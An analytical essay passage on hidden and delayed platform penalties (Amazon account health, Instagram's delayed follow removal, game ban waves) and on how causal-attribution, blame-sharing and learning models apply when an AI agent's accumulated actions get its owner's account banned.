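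Amazon shows its sellers more than GitHub or Gmail does. The March 2025 US version of Amazon's *Account Health Rating* describes a score from 0 to 1,000 that sellers can see in almost real time. A score of 200 or more is healthy, 100 to 199 means the account is at risk, and at 99 or below Amazon may deactivate it. New sellers start at 200, and Seller Labs, a vendor of tools for Amazon sellers, still described the same starting score in 2026. A new seller's first violation therefore puts the account at risk, unless completed orders have already added points.

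Most violations deduct between two and eight points. Leaving aside points gained from orders, a new seller would need 13 unrelated eight-point violations to fall below 100. Repeat violations can lower the score much faster because the deduction sometimes doubles each time a seller breaks the same policy. If an eight-point deduction doubled with every repeat, four violations would remove 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 120 points, taking the seller from 200 to 80. An agent could quickly commit all four by copying one faulty listing across a catalogue.

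The agent can read the score before it acts, but it cannot tell how many points a particular mistake would take away, because Amazon does not display exact point values. In Amazon's forum thread *Your Account Health Rating questions answered*, one seller reported losing four points without any violation or drop in sales. Amazon's formula may explain the loss, since sellers gain four points for every 200 orders completed in the past 180 days and lose them as those orders get too old to count.

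Amazon also limits repeat violations separately from the score. The maximum in 180 days is five for infringement policies and two for restricted products. A violation may still count towards that limit after a successful appeal has removed it from the seller's page, so the page may not show every violation that counts. If a seller reaches the limit, or commits one critical violation such as manipulating search results, the score drops to zero and the seller has three days to deal with the problem before deactivation. An owner who has left the account to an agent could easily miss that deadline.

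Amazon's *Protect your account from deactivation with Account Health Assurance* offers established sellers some protection. A seller who has kept a score of at least 250 for six months, with no more than ten days below it, can continue selling while working with Amazon's staff to resolve a problem. Amazon still reserves the right to deactivate any account immediately, whatever its score, if it suspects fraud or an attempt to get around its systems. An agent could therefore see a score of 600 and lose the account the same day over conduct that the score does not measure.

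## Why platforms hide detection and delay the penalty

Platforms could often tell an agent much sooner that something is wrong. *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a system that checked 25 billion user actions a day. When it had to decide before an action went through, it took less than 50 milliseconds. A platform with that speed could stop a doubtful ad immediately and explain why. Platforms often choose not to, largely because the same explanation would reach people who are trying to abuse the site.

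Suppose a platform has a secret limit on how many accounts a user may follow in a day, and blocks the first follow above it. A spammer can find the exact limit within a day by running a program that follows accounts until it gets an error. If the platform instead allows every follow and penalises the account two weeks later without giving a reason, he learns only that something in those two weeks triggered the penalty. The cause might be the number of follows, their timing, the network he used or a complaint. By the time he has tried a few variations, the platform may have changed the limit.

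Stein and colleagues describe this contest as a cycle with four phases. An attack begins, the platform detects it and prepares a response, the response works, and the attackers eventually notice and change their methods. The platform tries to shorten the first two phases, when the attackers have the advantage, and lengthen the last two. Hiding the response helps it do this. In the paper's example, when Facebook suspects an account of phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), the sender can still see the messages, but the intended victims can't.

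This argument supports hiding the response, but it doesn't obviously support delaying it. Stein and colleagues wanted Facebook to act fast. They preferred a 2 per cent false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1 per cent rate tomorrow, when the attack would affect 100,000. But some penalties, such as bans, can't be hidden, so a platform can only make it hard to tell what prompted them. Delaying the penalty is one way to do that.

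### The experiment on Instagram

The best evidence that delay works comes from a controlled experiment on Instagram in 2017, reported in *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018). The researchers, from UC San Diego and Facebook, studied five services that sold likes and followers. Customers gave the services their Instagram logins, and the services operated the accounts. A hosted agent that holds a user's login works in a similar way, though these services sold something that Instagram's terms forbade. Three of the services used customers' accounts to follow and like strangers, hoping that some would follow or like them back. The other two made their customers' accounts follow and like one another.

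Just over a million accounts used Hublaagram, the most popular of the services, during 90 days in late 2017. Instagram could identify the customers' accounts, but the researchers chose not to block them because their owners also used them normally. Instead, they acted only on individual likes and follows above a daily threshold for each account. They excluded one service, Followersgratis, from this part of the study because Instagram's existing defences were already limiting it.

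The threshold depended on the network that the traffic came from. For networks that carried both ordinary users and the services, the researchers set it at the 99th percentile of daily likes and follows among accounts that did not use the services, which limited false positives to at most 1 per cent. Other networks carried only the services' traffic, so there were no ordinary users to protect, and the researchers used the 25th percentile of activity. They calculated the thresholds at the start of each experiment and kept them fixed so that nobody could shift them by changing behaviour.

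The researchers compared two countermeasures. In the first, Instagram blocked an action immediately. In the second, Instagram let a follow succeed and removed it one day later. The researchers could not arrange delayed removal for likes, so they compared the two countermeasures only for follows.

The researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal bins. For six weeks, they applied blocking to one bin, delayed removal to another, and neither to a control bin, so the countermeasures affected at most 20 per cent of each service's customers. In a second experiment, lasting two weeks, they kept the same 10 per cent of accounts as a control and applied delayed removal to the other 90 per cent in the first week and blocking in the second.

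When Instagram blocked follows, all the services immediately cut each account's activity to below the threshold, then kept probing for it. The reaction looked automatic, and the researchers found that one service's publicly available code checked for blocks. When Instagram instead let follows through and later removed every one above the threshold, none of the services reacted. The narrow experiment alone might have affected too few customers for the services to notice, but the result was the same when the experiment covered 90 per cent of customers.

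The results for likes were less uniform. In the six-week experiment, only Hublaagram reacted to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks. The researchers suggest Hublaagram may first have had to write software to detect the blocks.

Instagram continued to block likes and remove follows for some months afterwards. All the services eventually moved their likes to where Instagram wasn't blocking them. Hublaagram later stopped taking payments because it could no longer deliver reliably. Another operation moved its follows away, then moved them back to where Instagram was still removing follows a day after they were made, so it probably never worked out what was happening.

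DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy, partly because services then take longer to find out how Instagram detects them. They add that customers are less likely to complain, which helps because complaints push the services to adapt. This advantage depends on customers not noticing that the follows they paid for disappeared the next day.

The experiment is weaker evidence for delayed bans, because the researchers removed actions but left the accounts open. A customer who loses an account will notice and will probably tell the service. It is also unclear how long the effect would last today. The services could have checked whether the previous day's follows were still there, and a modern agent could easily do this if its developer thought of it.

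### Ban waves in online games

Some game companies have explained why they delay bans. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and Valorant, tries to block cheating software outright. But the software's developers can sometimes learn from an immediate block how Riot caught them, according to a member of Riot's anti-cheat team who writes as mirageofpenguins. In those cases Riot detects the software silently and acts "on a delay", so that the bans seem arbitrary.

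The same post describes traps the team hid in the League of Legends program in 2023. Each trap worked only once, because cheaters studied the resulting bans and soon found it. Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT* lists "delayed suspension" as the penalty for an account that belongs to someone Riot has banned before.

Valve seems to have delayed bans for about twenty years. *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on the Valve Developer Community wiki, reports that since 2005 Valve's system has flagged an account as soon as it detects a cheat but given the player no sign until later, usually at least a few days. *Goals and methodology*, an unofficial copy of Valve's documentation, also describes a delay of a few days and says it is meant to make it hard for cheaters to know whether Valve can detect a particular cheat.

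In a ban wave, a company collects offending accounts over time and bans them together. Players who cheated on different days, perhaps with different versions of the software, lose their accounts at the same time, so the date of the ban is little help in working out what the company detected or when.

Companies may also wait because they are unsure. Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, said its ban waves take time because it wants to be certain that a player is cheating before it suspends the account, as reported in HotHardware's *Blizzard Drops Ban Hammer On Thousands Of World Of Warcraft Bot Cheaters*. This kind of delay is good for honest players, but a player can't tell whether a company is still checking its evidence or finished weeks ago.

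Delaying a penalty lets the abuse continue. Riot Games reported that cheaters in Valorant multiplied during a holiday period when its team could not release new detections and so did not catch them immediately. Riot hadn't chosen that delay, but a deliberate one would have a similar effect. A large wave of bans may not reduce cheating for long. In remarks published by Wowhead, a games site, Blizzard's developers said that players may see more bots after a wave, because bot operators open new accounts and start again.

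These drawbacks probably explain why Riot delays only some bans. In the post, mirageofpenguins presents faster bans as an achievement and says most cheaters last only a few games.

### When a hidden rule makes worse decisions

All these companies assume that a rule is harder to game if people can't see it. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, examines this assumption mathematically. In its standard model, an organisation chooses a rule for sorting people into two groups, such as approved and rejected. People see the rule and can change some of their traits to get approved, though this takes effort or money. The organisation anticipates these changes when it chooses the rule.

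*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the organisation hides the rule and people have to guess it from decisions about others. It quotes Hardt and colleagues' original 2016 paper on the model: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Rules leak, and outsiders can learn about them from results. In Germany, for example, volunteers pooled their data to reverse-engineer a secret credit score.

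A small error in people's guesses about a hidden rule can do a lot of damage. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true credit score of 55 or more. Applicants can inflate their scores by up to 5 points, for instance by holding several credit cards, so the lender sets the cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with a true score between 55 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody below 55 can reach it, so the lender approves exactly the people it wants to.

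Now suppose the lender hides the bar and applicants believe it is 59. Those between 55 and 59 raise their scores only to 59, and those between 59 and 60 do nothing because they think they have passed. The lender rejects both groups, so a one-point error denies the loan to every qualified applicant between 55 and 60. An agent would be in much the same position if it kept its principal's account just below a rumoured limit and the real limit was slightly lower.

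Ghalme and colleagues measure the damage with what they call the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is hidden − error rate when the same rule is public

Secrecy can make the organisation's own decisions less accurate. The paper proves that this must happen when secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule gets 5 per cent of people wrong, and hiding it changes the outcome for 12 per cent. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections of old mistakes, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In the model, everyone whose outcome changes goes from approval to rejection.

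The researchers also ran simulations with 20,222 real loan records from the lending site Prosper. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each simulated applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the lender rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have approved. One simulated applicant saw that most of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she changed her details to avoid the same result. The lender rejected her, though it would have approved her original details.

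Secrecy can also help. The lender in these simulations hid its rule but mistakenly expected applicants to respond as if they could see it. The paper shows that an organisation can learn a good rule if it can predict how people will guess what it is. A platform that regularly retrains its models on users' behaviour might therefore avoid some of the damage. The paper's model also leaves out spammers who test a platform every day with new accounts, the main reason platforms give for secrecy. So the paper refutes the idea that hiding a rule always improves decisions, but it doesn't settle whether Meta or Valve should publish theirs.

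### The cost to people who would have complied

The Instagram result can also support blocking follows immediately. When Instagram did this, the services immediately cut their follows to the permitted level. A well-meaning agent would presumably do the same and, unlike the services, would have no reason to keep probing. If Instagram removed the follows later instead, the agent would keep exceeding the threshold every day because each follow would succeed.

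Valve's policy shows how secrecy about detection can hurt an honest user. According to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*, the company won't tell a player which program led to a ban, since this "would only benefit cheat developers". But naming the program would also help a player who didn't know it was there. Mistaken bans at Riot usually result from malware, according to mirageofpenguins. Steam Support suggests that players who can't find the cheat on their computer consider wiping the hard drive and reinstalling the operating system. Valve won't accept an appeal, even if someone else was using the account, but it automatically removes a ban if its own investigation finds a mistake.

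Defenders of secrecy can argue that honest people rarely come near the threshold and so have little need for an explanation. Some evidence supports this. DeKoven and colleagues received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users during their experiments. Riot once lifted bans for players who wrote apologies, and within six months it had banned 91 per cent of those accounts again for the same kind of cheating. But complaints are a poor measure of mistakes when the countermeasure is designed to go unnoticed, because an ordinary user whose follow disappeared after a day might never have known.

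The reply depends on how much a person can do by hand, so it becomes much weaker once honest people use agents. Suppose a network has 10,000 ordinary Instagram users and the 99th percentile is 100 follows a day, which about 100 users exceed. Then 500 users start using agents that each make 200 follows a day. If the platform keeps the threshold at 100, all 500 exceed it, along with about 95 of the other 9,500. That is almost 6 per cent of the original users, and the threshold was meant to catch no more than 1 per cent.

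If the platform recalculated the percentile with the agents included, the threshold would rise to about 200 and most of the 500 would be safe. But DeKoven and colleagues calculated theirs from accounts that did not use the services, and a platform that regards agents as unwanted automation would probably exclude them too, which would keep the threshold near 100. The 500 are false positives only if the platform's rules allow agents. Either way, their owners may not intend to deceive anyone, and they would be well over the threshold without having seen it.

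Secrecy also affects users unequally. When mirageofpenguins wrote the post, a cheater could buy a fresh League of Legends account, already played up to level 30, for about $1.99. He can afford to lose several accounts to learn what Riot detects. The pottery shop's owner has only one advertising account, so if she finds the threshold by losing it, she learns too late. In the loan simulations, too, hiding the rule did the most harm to applicants who had seen the fewest decisions. Delaying the penalty does slow each of the cheater's experiments, which may justify the delay when a platform faces many cheaters and few honest mistakes. The balance between the two could change as more account holders use agents.

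A platform can warn users without publishing its thresholds. Stein and colleagues distinguish real people who overuse Facebook's features, for example by sending friend requests to many strangers, from fake and hijacked accounts. Facebook deleted the fake accounts but educated these real users about the problems they were causing. Fortune (2018) reported that Instagram began its 2018 action against apps that sold followers with a message asking people who might have unknowingly shared their logins to change their passwords. Those who ignored the message risked losing some features.

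An account holder who gets such a message learns what to stop, but not how much of it the platform will tolerate. DeKoven and colleagues did not test one, so it is uncertain how much it would help abusers. If Meta told the pottery shop's owner that her account was copying ads too often, she could turn off the copying the same day. A spammer who got the same message would learn that Meta watches for copied ads, but he would still have to work out how much copying Meta allows.

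## Why no single action shows the harm

Suppose the pottery shop's owner gets no such warning. After the ban, she has only the agent's log, and she wants to know which action got her banned. There may be no single action responsible, in which case even the platform's scoring formula would not help her find one. A small model with made-up numbers shows why.

### An invented account

In the model, every action adds one point to the account's risk score. The score also loses 5 per cent of its value each night, so old actions gradually stop counting:

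S(t) = 0.95 × S(t−1) + a

Here S(t) is the score at the end of day t, and a is the number of actions that day. The platform bans the account seven days after the score crosses the threshold of 300, whatever the account does in the meantime.

If the number of actions per day stays constant, the score settles at 20 times that number, where the nightly loss equals the day's additions. The owner has long made 5 changes a day to her ads, so her score has settled at 100. Then an agent takes over and makes 20 a day. The score rises toward 400, and after t days it is 400 − 300 × 0.95^t.

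| End of day | Agent's actions so far | Risk score | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | The agent is about to take over |
| 7 | 140 | 190.5 | |
| 14 | 280 | 253.7 | |
| 21 | 420 | 297.8 | |
| 22 | 440 | 302.9 | The score crosses the threshold |
| 29 | 580 | 332.2 | The platform bans the account |

All 580 requests succeed, and the log for day 22 looks just like the log for day 21. When the ban arrives, the owner will probably look first at what the agent did that day or the day before. But the last 140 actions, almost a quarter of the total, came after the risk score crossed the threshold. If the agent had stopped on the morning of day 23, the platform would still have banned the account on day 29.

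The agent could have kept the account by working more slowly. The score never crosses 300 at any constant rate up to 15 actions a day, but at 16 it crosses on day 47, and the ban follows on day 54. An agent that ran one account at 15 actions a day and another at 16 would see every action succeed on both for more than seven weeks, so it could not learn from its log that 15 is the limit.

The owner's earlier activity also counts toward the score and still accounts for 32.4 of the 302.9 points on day 22. If the agent had started on an account with a score of zero, the score would have crossed the threshold on day 28 instead.

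### Removing one action at a time

A natural way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal and tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

No single action in the model passes this test. Without one of the actions on day 22, the score that day would have been 301.9. Without one of the actions on day 1, which had faded to about a third of a point by then, it would have been 302.6. Both scores are still above the threshold of 300. To keep the score below the threshold on day 22, the agent would have had to skip three actions that day or nine on day 1. Even then, the score would have crossed the threshold on day 23, and the ban would have come one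 day later than it did.

Recalculating the score after every action would not identify a single action as the cause. The eighteenth action on day 22 would then take the score past 300, but if the agent had skipped it, the nineteenth would have done the same.

When two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, courts reject the but-for test's implication that neither fire caused the damage. They also hold people liable in cases with three factors, any two of which would have been enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The shop's account resembles those cases, but with 440 factors.

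Software for diagnosing failed AI agents has the same difficulty. Researchers call the task failure attribution and usually define it as a search for one step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the correct answer as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes long logs in which "only one early decision" introduces the error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to judge the log, with instructions that include "Select ONE step".

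Tracing a failure to a single step works in many cases. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and reports the resulting count at step 19. For each plausible cause, the method checks whether a correct alternative at that step would have turned failure into success, and it selects step 16. In the shop's log, no step would pass this check. A tool that has to choose a step would still choose one, and the owner might then forbid the agent to copy a particular ad while it continued to take 20 actions a day.

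*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that allows for joint causes. The method returns to a step in a recorded run, lets the agent decide again, and runs the task forward many times to see how often the bad outcome still occurs. Shah notes that testing steps separately gives the wrong answer when two steps cause a failure only together. If each is tested while the other stays bad, each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the real one. In the shop's account, testing actions separately errs in the opposite direction, because the effects of all 440 actions add up to zero.

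Shah proposes splitting the credit between steps. In an artificial test where a failure needed two bad steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. The owner could not use it on her account because it needs many reruns, and she cannot repeat the month on Meta with one ad removed. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because real tools with side effects are out of scope.

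### Sharing out the blame

Other tests assume that many actions can each be part of a cause. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes one that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985, which defines a cause as a "necessary element in a sufficient set", or NESS. An action counts as a cause if some set of conditions was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that action.

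All 440 actions up to the crossing meet this test. For example, if the agent had skipped one action on day 22 and two on day 21, the remaining actions and the owner's history would still have been just enough to cross the threshold, with a score of 300.04 on day 22. If it had also skipped one action on day 1, the score would have been 299.7, below the threshold. The last 140 actions fail the test because they came after the crossing. The owner can therefore rule out the last week's actions, but can't tell which of the 440 earlier ones mattered most.

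Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that a test based on causal sets may treat conduct as a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Each of the 440 actions was neither necessary nor sufficient for the ban. But if none of them counts as a cause, then nothing the agent did caused the ban, which is hard to accept when a slower agent would have kept the account.

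Causes can also come in degrees. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, sets an action's degree of responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters must switch before any one remaining vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the shop's account, two other actions must be removed before an action on day 22 becomes decisive, so its degree is 1/3. Actions on day 21 also get 1/3, and all earlier ones get 1/4.

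The figures for all 440 actions add up to about 113 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", although it always lies between 0 and 1.

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by putting the players of a game in random order and measuring how much each player adds when they join those before them. A player's value is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

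We can apply this to the ban by starting with the owner's 32.4 points and adding the agent's 440 actions in random order, each with the points it still had on day 22. Each order has exactly one action that takes the total past 300, and an action's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which it is that action. The share is about 0.37 per cent for an action on day 22 and about 0.13 per cent for one on day 1, roughly in proportion to the points each still had.

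Dividing blame into shares is a sensible way to split a bill, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what would have prevented the harm. Removing 1 per cent of the blame would at most delay the ban, not remove 1 per cent of it. A US appeals court faced a similar problem in a Wisconsin pollution case, Courthouse News reported. The court refused to base one company's share of the cleanup costs on its share of the pollution, because the need for cleanup did not rise in proportion to the amount each mill discharged.

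Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) found another weakness when they studied blame among cooperating agents in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Shapley shares always add up to the group's total loss, but an agent's share can rise after it improves its behaviour. A simpler measure blames each agent according to how much better the group would do if that agent alone changed to behave as well as possible. It never penalises an agent for improving, but it can assign very little blame when the agents need to change together. If each of the shop's 440 actions were a separate agent, the simpler measure would assign no blame at all.

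### The cost of one more action

The agent has to decide before it knows the result, so it needs to know the chance of harm more than its share of the blame. Some courts also consider probability when they cannot establish what would have happened without an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask whether the act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was.

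Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

An agent that checks each action separately could reason that one more can't matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues against the same excuse in ethics. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but one in 25 triggers an order. A customer who cannot see the count therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, which is an expected effect of one chicken per purchase.

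The same reasoning applies to the account. Suppose the agent knows the formula but not the threshold, which is already more than a real agent would know. It believes that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 500. For a peak score in that range,

chance of a ban = (peak score − 100) / 400

so each point added to the peak adds 0.25 percentage points of risk. Say the agent plans to work for 22 days and then hand the account back to the owner. The score will peak at 302.9, and the chance of a ban is 50.7 per cent. One more action on the last day would add the full 0.25 points of risk. One more on the first day would add about 0.09, since most of its effect will have faded by the peak. If a ban would cost the owner £10,000, the two actions have expected costs of £25 and about £8.50.

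These small risks add up to the right total. Over the 22 days, the agent takes 330 more actions than the owner would have taken. Together, these extra actions raise the peak by 202.9 points and the risk by 50.7 percentage points. Each action had zero effect under the but-for test because the test used the real threshold of 300. Beforehand, the threshold might have been 302.5, in which case one fewer action on day 22 would have saved the account.

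If the agent plans to continue indefinitely, it should compare rates instead of single actions, because skipping one action would only slow the score's climb towards 400, where the chance of a ban is 75 per cent.

| Actions a day | Score approaches | Chance of an eventual ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 200 | 25% |
| 15 | 300 | 50% |
| 20 | 400 | 75% |
| 25 | 500 | 100% |

Each extra daily action adds 5 percentage points of risk, or £500 of expected cost. Going from 15 actions a day to 20 therefore adds £2,500 of expected cost, and makes sense only if the faster pace earns the shop more than that. The but-for test also becomes useful if the agent applies it to the whole plan, because the ban would not have happened without a pace above 15 actions a day, even though no single action was necessary for it.

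The other measures help much less with this choice. The NESS test and the degree of responsibility explain an outcome that has already happened, and before the ban there isn't one. Shares have a different problem, which Kagan illustrates with five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems right to stay, even if he could have saved someone else elsewhere, because his share doesn't show that his help made no difference. The Shapley value can divide the chance of a ban instead of an actual ban, but the agent would first have to estimate that chance, which requires a belief about the threshold.

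Because enforcement is delayed, a log that shows no enforcement is less reassuring. On the evening of day 22, even an agent that knew about the seven-day delay could conclude only that the score had not crossed the threshold by day 15, when it was 261. Given the agent's beliefs, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that the score had crossed the threshold since then and a ban was coming.

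All of these risks depend on what the agent initially believes about the threshold. If it had good reason to think the threshold was at least 350, the 22-day plan would carry no risk. On a real platform, an agent will seldom have much basis for choosing one range over another.

### Where the model fails

Some of the results depend on the exact numbers. If the threshold had been 302 instead of 300, skipping any one action on day 21 or 22 would have kept the score below it on day 22. Each of those actions would then have passed the but-for test for that day's crossing, although skipping it would only have delayed the crossing to day 23.

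A more serious limit is that real scores are not simple sums. In LinkedIn's sequence model, for example, the effect of one action depends on the actions around it. Removing an action could therefore lower such a score a lot or even raise it, and halving the number of actions need not halve the score. Real platforms probably don't have a single safe rate like the 15 a day in the simple-sum model.

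Some penalties follow from a single act, as with Meta's bans for one "egregious" violation. Suppose one of the owner's five actions on a day before the agent arrives adds 250 points instead of one. The score jumps from 100 to 349, but would have been 99 without that action. The but-for test then clearly identifies that action as the cause, and a tool that searches the log for one decisive step could find it.

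## What learning and side-effect methods can do with a hidden, late penalty

The agent in the invented account knew how the score worked but not the threshold, whereas a real agent knows neither. Several fields have studied decisions whose harm is hidden, late or irreversible, usually in advertising, epidemics or climate change. Their results show how much an agent could learn about its principal's account, and under what conditions.

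### The account as a partly hidden world

The standard mathematical model of the agent's position is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states of the world, actions that change the state, rewards, and observations that depend on the state but need not reveal it. For the pottery shop, the state includes the ads, the budget, the risk score, the threshold, and whether a ban is already pending. The agent observes the ads, the budget, and the result of each request.

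Since the agent can't see the full state, it has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Say it starts with a 20 per cent probability that the account is in trouble, and then a request succeeds. If the platform accepts every request from both healthy and troubled accounts, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

so the probability stays at 20 per cent, and it would stay there after 4,000 successes. In fact the agent should become more worried as it works, because its own actions may be raising the score. It can only get this from a model of how the platform behaves, since no response will show it. The one observation that does carry some information is that the account is still open.

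The right belief about the hidden risk score depends on the account's full history, so the agent needs that history or a good summary of it. An agent whose memory ends with the session has neither, and may mistake a heavily used account for a fresh one.

Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a related kind of forgetting in an economic model of environmental risk. They treat a decision-maker as a series of selves who each act briefly. Past an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe becomes more likely. If an earlier self departs from the plan and does more damage, later selves who can't see this remain too optimistic that the tipping point is still ahead. In the model, this makes them more cautious than they should be, because they think there is still something to protect. A forgetful AI agent might well share this optimism, but it would share the caution only if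 it were considering a tipping point at all.

Using several agents on one account causes a similar problem. If the shop's owner has one agent for ads, one for budgets and one for audiences, and each limits itself to ten changes a day, the platform can receive up to thirty, plus any the owner makes by hand. No agent could determine the total from its own log. A shared log would show the agents' combined changes, but not the risk score.

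### Learning from late, mixed-up results

Learning is sometimes possible even when feedback arrives late and is hard to trace to a particular action. In the bandit problem, a well-known model of learning by trial and error, a player repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and gets a random reward whose average depends on the arm. The player's regret is how much more reward it would have earned on average by always choosing the best arm.

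*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a harder version of this problem. Each reward arrives after a random delay, and the player sees only the total that arrives in each round, without learning which earlier choices produced it. One of the paper's examples is online advertising, where a sale may come long after the customer saw the ad.

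They solve this by playing one arm for a long stretch, so most of the rewards that arrive during it come from that arm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and those that arrive in the wrong stretch change a stretch's expected total by no more than the average delay in rounds. If the average delay is 7 rounds and a stretch lasts 700, they shift its expected average reward by at most 0.01. The player then drops any arm that is clearly worse than the best one and tests the rest more precisely.

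With K arms, T rounds and an average delay of E[τ], the worst-case regret grows no faster than

√(K × T × log K) + K × E[τ]

up to a constant factor. This holds if the player knows the average delay and an upper limit on the delay, and the limit is not too large. The second term does not grow with the number of rounds, so the cost of the delay becomes negligible in the long run. Remarkably, an earlier algorithm that knew which choice had produced each reward had a guarantee of about the same size.

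Learning can still take a very long time, though. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 for 250,000 rounds. In one test with widely varying delays, a version of their algorithm had only just ruled out the worse arm by the end.

The pottery shop's agent could use this method to find out which ad sells best, but not how much copying leads to a ban. The bandit player can make a bad choice thousands of times and keep playing, whereas the agent's first ban would end the experiment just as it provided the first clear evidence about the threshold. The method also assumes that an arm's average reward stays the same however often the player has used it, but a risk score adds up past actions. To get clean data about copying, the agent would have to copy ads for weeks without a break, which could itself cause a ban.

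### A ban that may already be on its way

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, start by assuming that a catastrophe ends everything. In their model, a planner controls a quantity such as the number of infected people in an epidemic. If that quantity ever exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe when it arrives but not the moment it is triggered. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice breaks.

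They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't arrived yet:

legacy = 1 − (1 − F) / p

Here F is the probability that the threshold is below the highest level ever tried, and p is the probability of getting this far without a catastrophe, both judged at the outset.

In the shop example, the quantity is the agent's daily pace. Suppose the agent raises its pace in one jump and believes this has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the platform's threshold. Once triggered, a ban takes ten days on average to arrive, and its chance of arriving each day is the same however long it has been pending, as Liski and Salanié assume.

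| Days since the jump | Chance of getting this far without a ban | Chance that a ban is pending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 2.1% |

Two shops could therefore be working at the same pace with equally clean logs and face very different risks. If one sped up 30 days ago and the other 2 days ago, the first has about a 2 per cent chance of a pending ban and the second about 26 per cent. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) make the same point about environmental risk in *Acting in the Darkness*, a later version of their paper. Survival so far is reassuring if the damage happened long ago, but almost uninformative after a recent sharp rise.

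An agent could use this result without a perfect memory. With this kind of delay, three numbers summarise the past: the current level, the highest level ever tried, and the chance of getting this far. The agent could pass them from one session to the next in a short note.

The same model also has a less comfortable implication. Where the best plan is to go up to some level and stop there, the planner stops at the point where

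gain from going slightly higher = d × [(1 − legacy) × h × D + legacy × D′]

D is the loss from a catastrophe, and h is the chance that going slightly higher triggers one when none is pending. D′ is the extra loss from being at the higher level when a pending catastrophe arrives. The factor d is slightly below 1 because later losses count for less.

Ignoring d, suppose that one more change a day would earn the shop £150 over the season. The change has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a ban that costs £10,000, so h × D is £200. If a ban is already pending, the change can't trigger one, but it earns only £50 before the ban takes away the other £100, which is D′. At a legacy of zero, the extra change has an expected cost of £200 and isn't worth making. That cost falls as the legacy rises, and equals the £150 gain at a legacy of 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, an agent following the formula would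 speed up because it thought the account was probably lost.

Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and show that it is optimal under certain conditions. In their simulation of an epidemic, a planner who gives priority to the economy stops the rise at an infection level of 50 if no catastrophe can be pending. That stopping level approaches 110 as a pending catastrophe becomes certain.

The advice reverses if D′ is large enough compared with h × D. A planner who mainly wants to prevent deaths, and who fears that a health-system collapse is pending, first imposes a lockdown to limit the damage. If no collapse comes, she gradually lets infections return to their earlier level. For an account, whether the advice reverses depends on whether what the agent does between crossing the threshold and the ban makes the loss worse, for instance by weakening an appeal or spreading the penalty to linked accounts.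 This seems likely on some platforms, and would give an agent that suspects a pending ban a reason to slow down.

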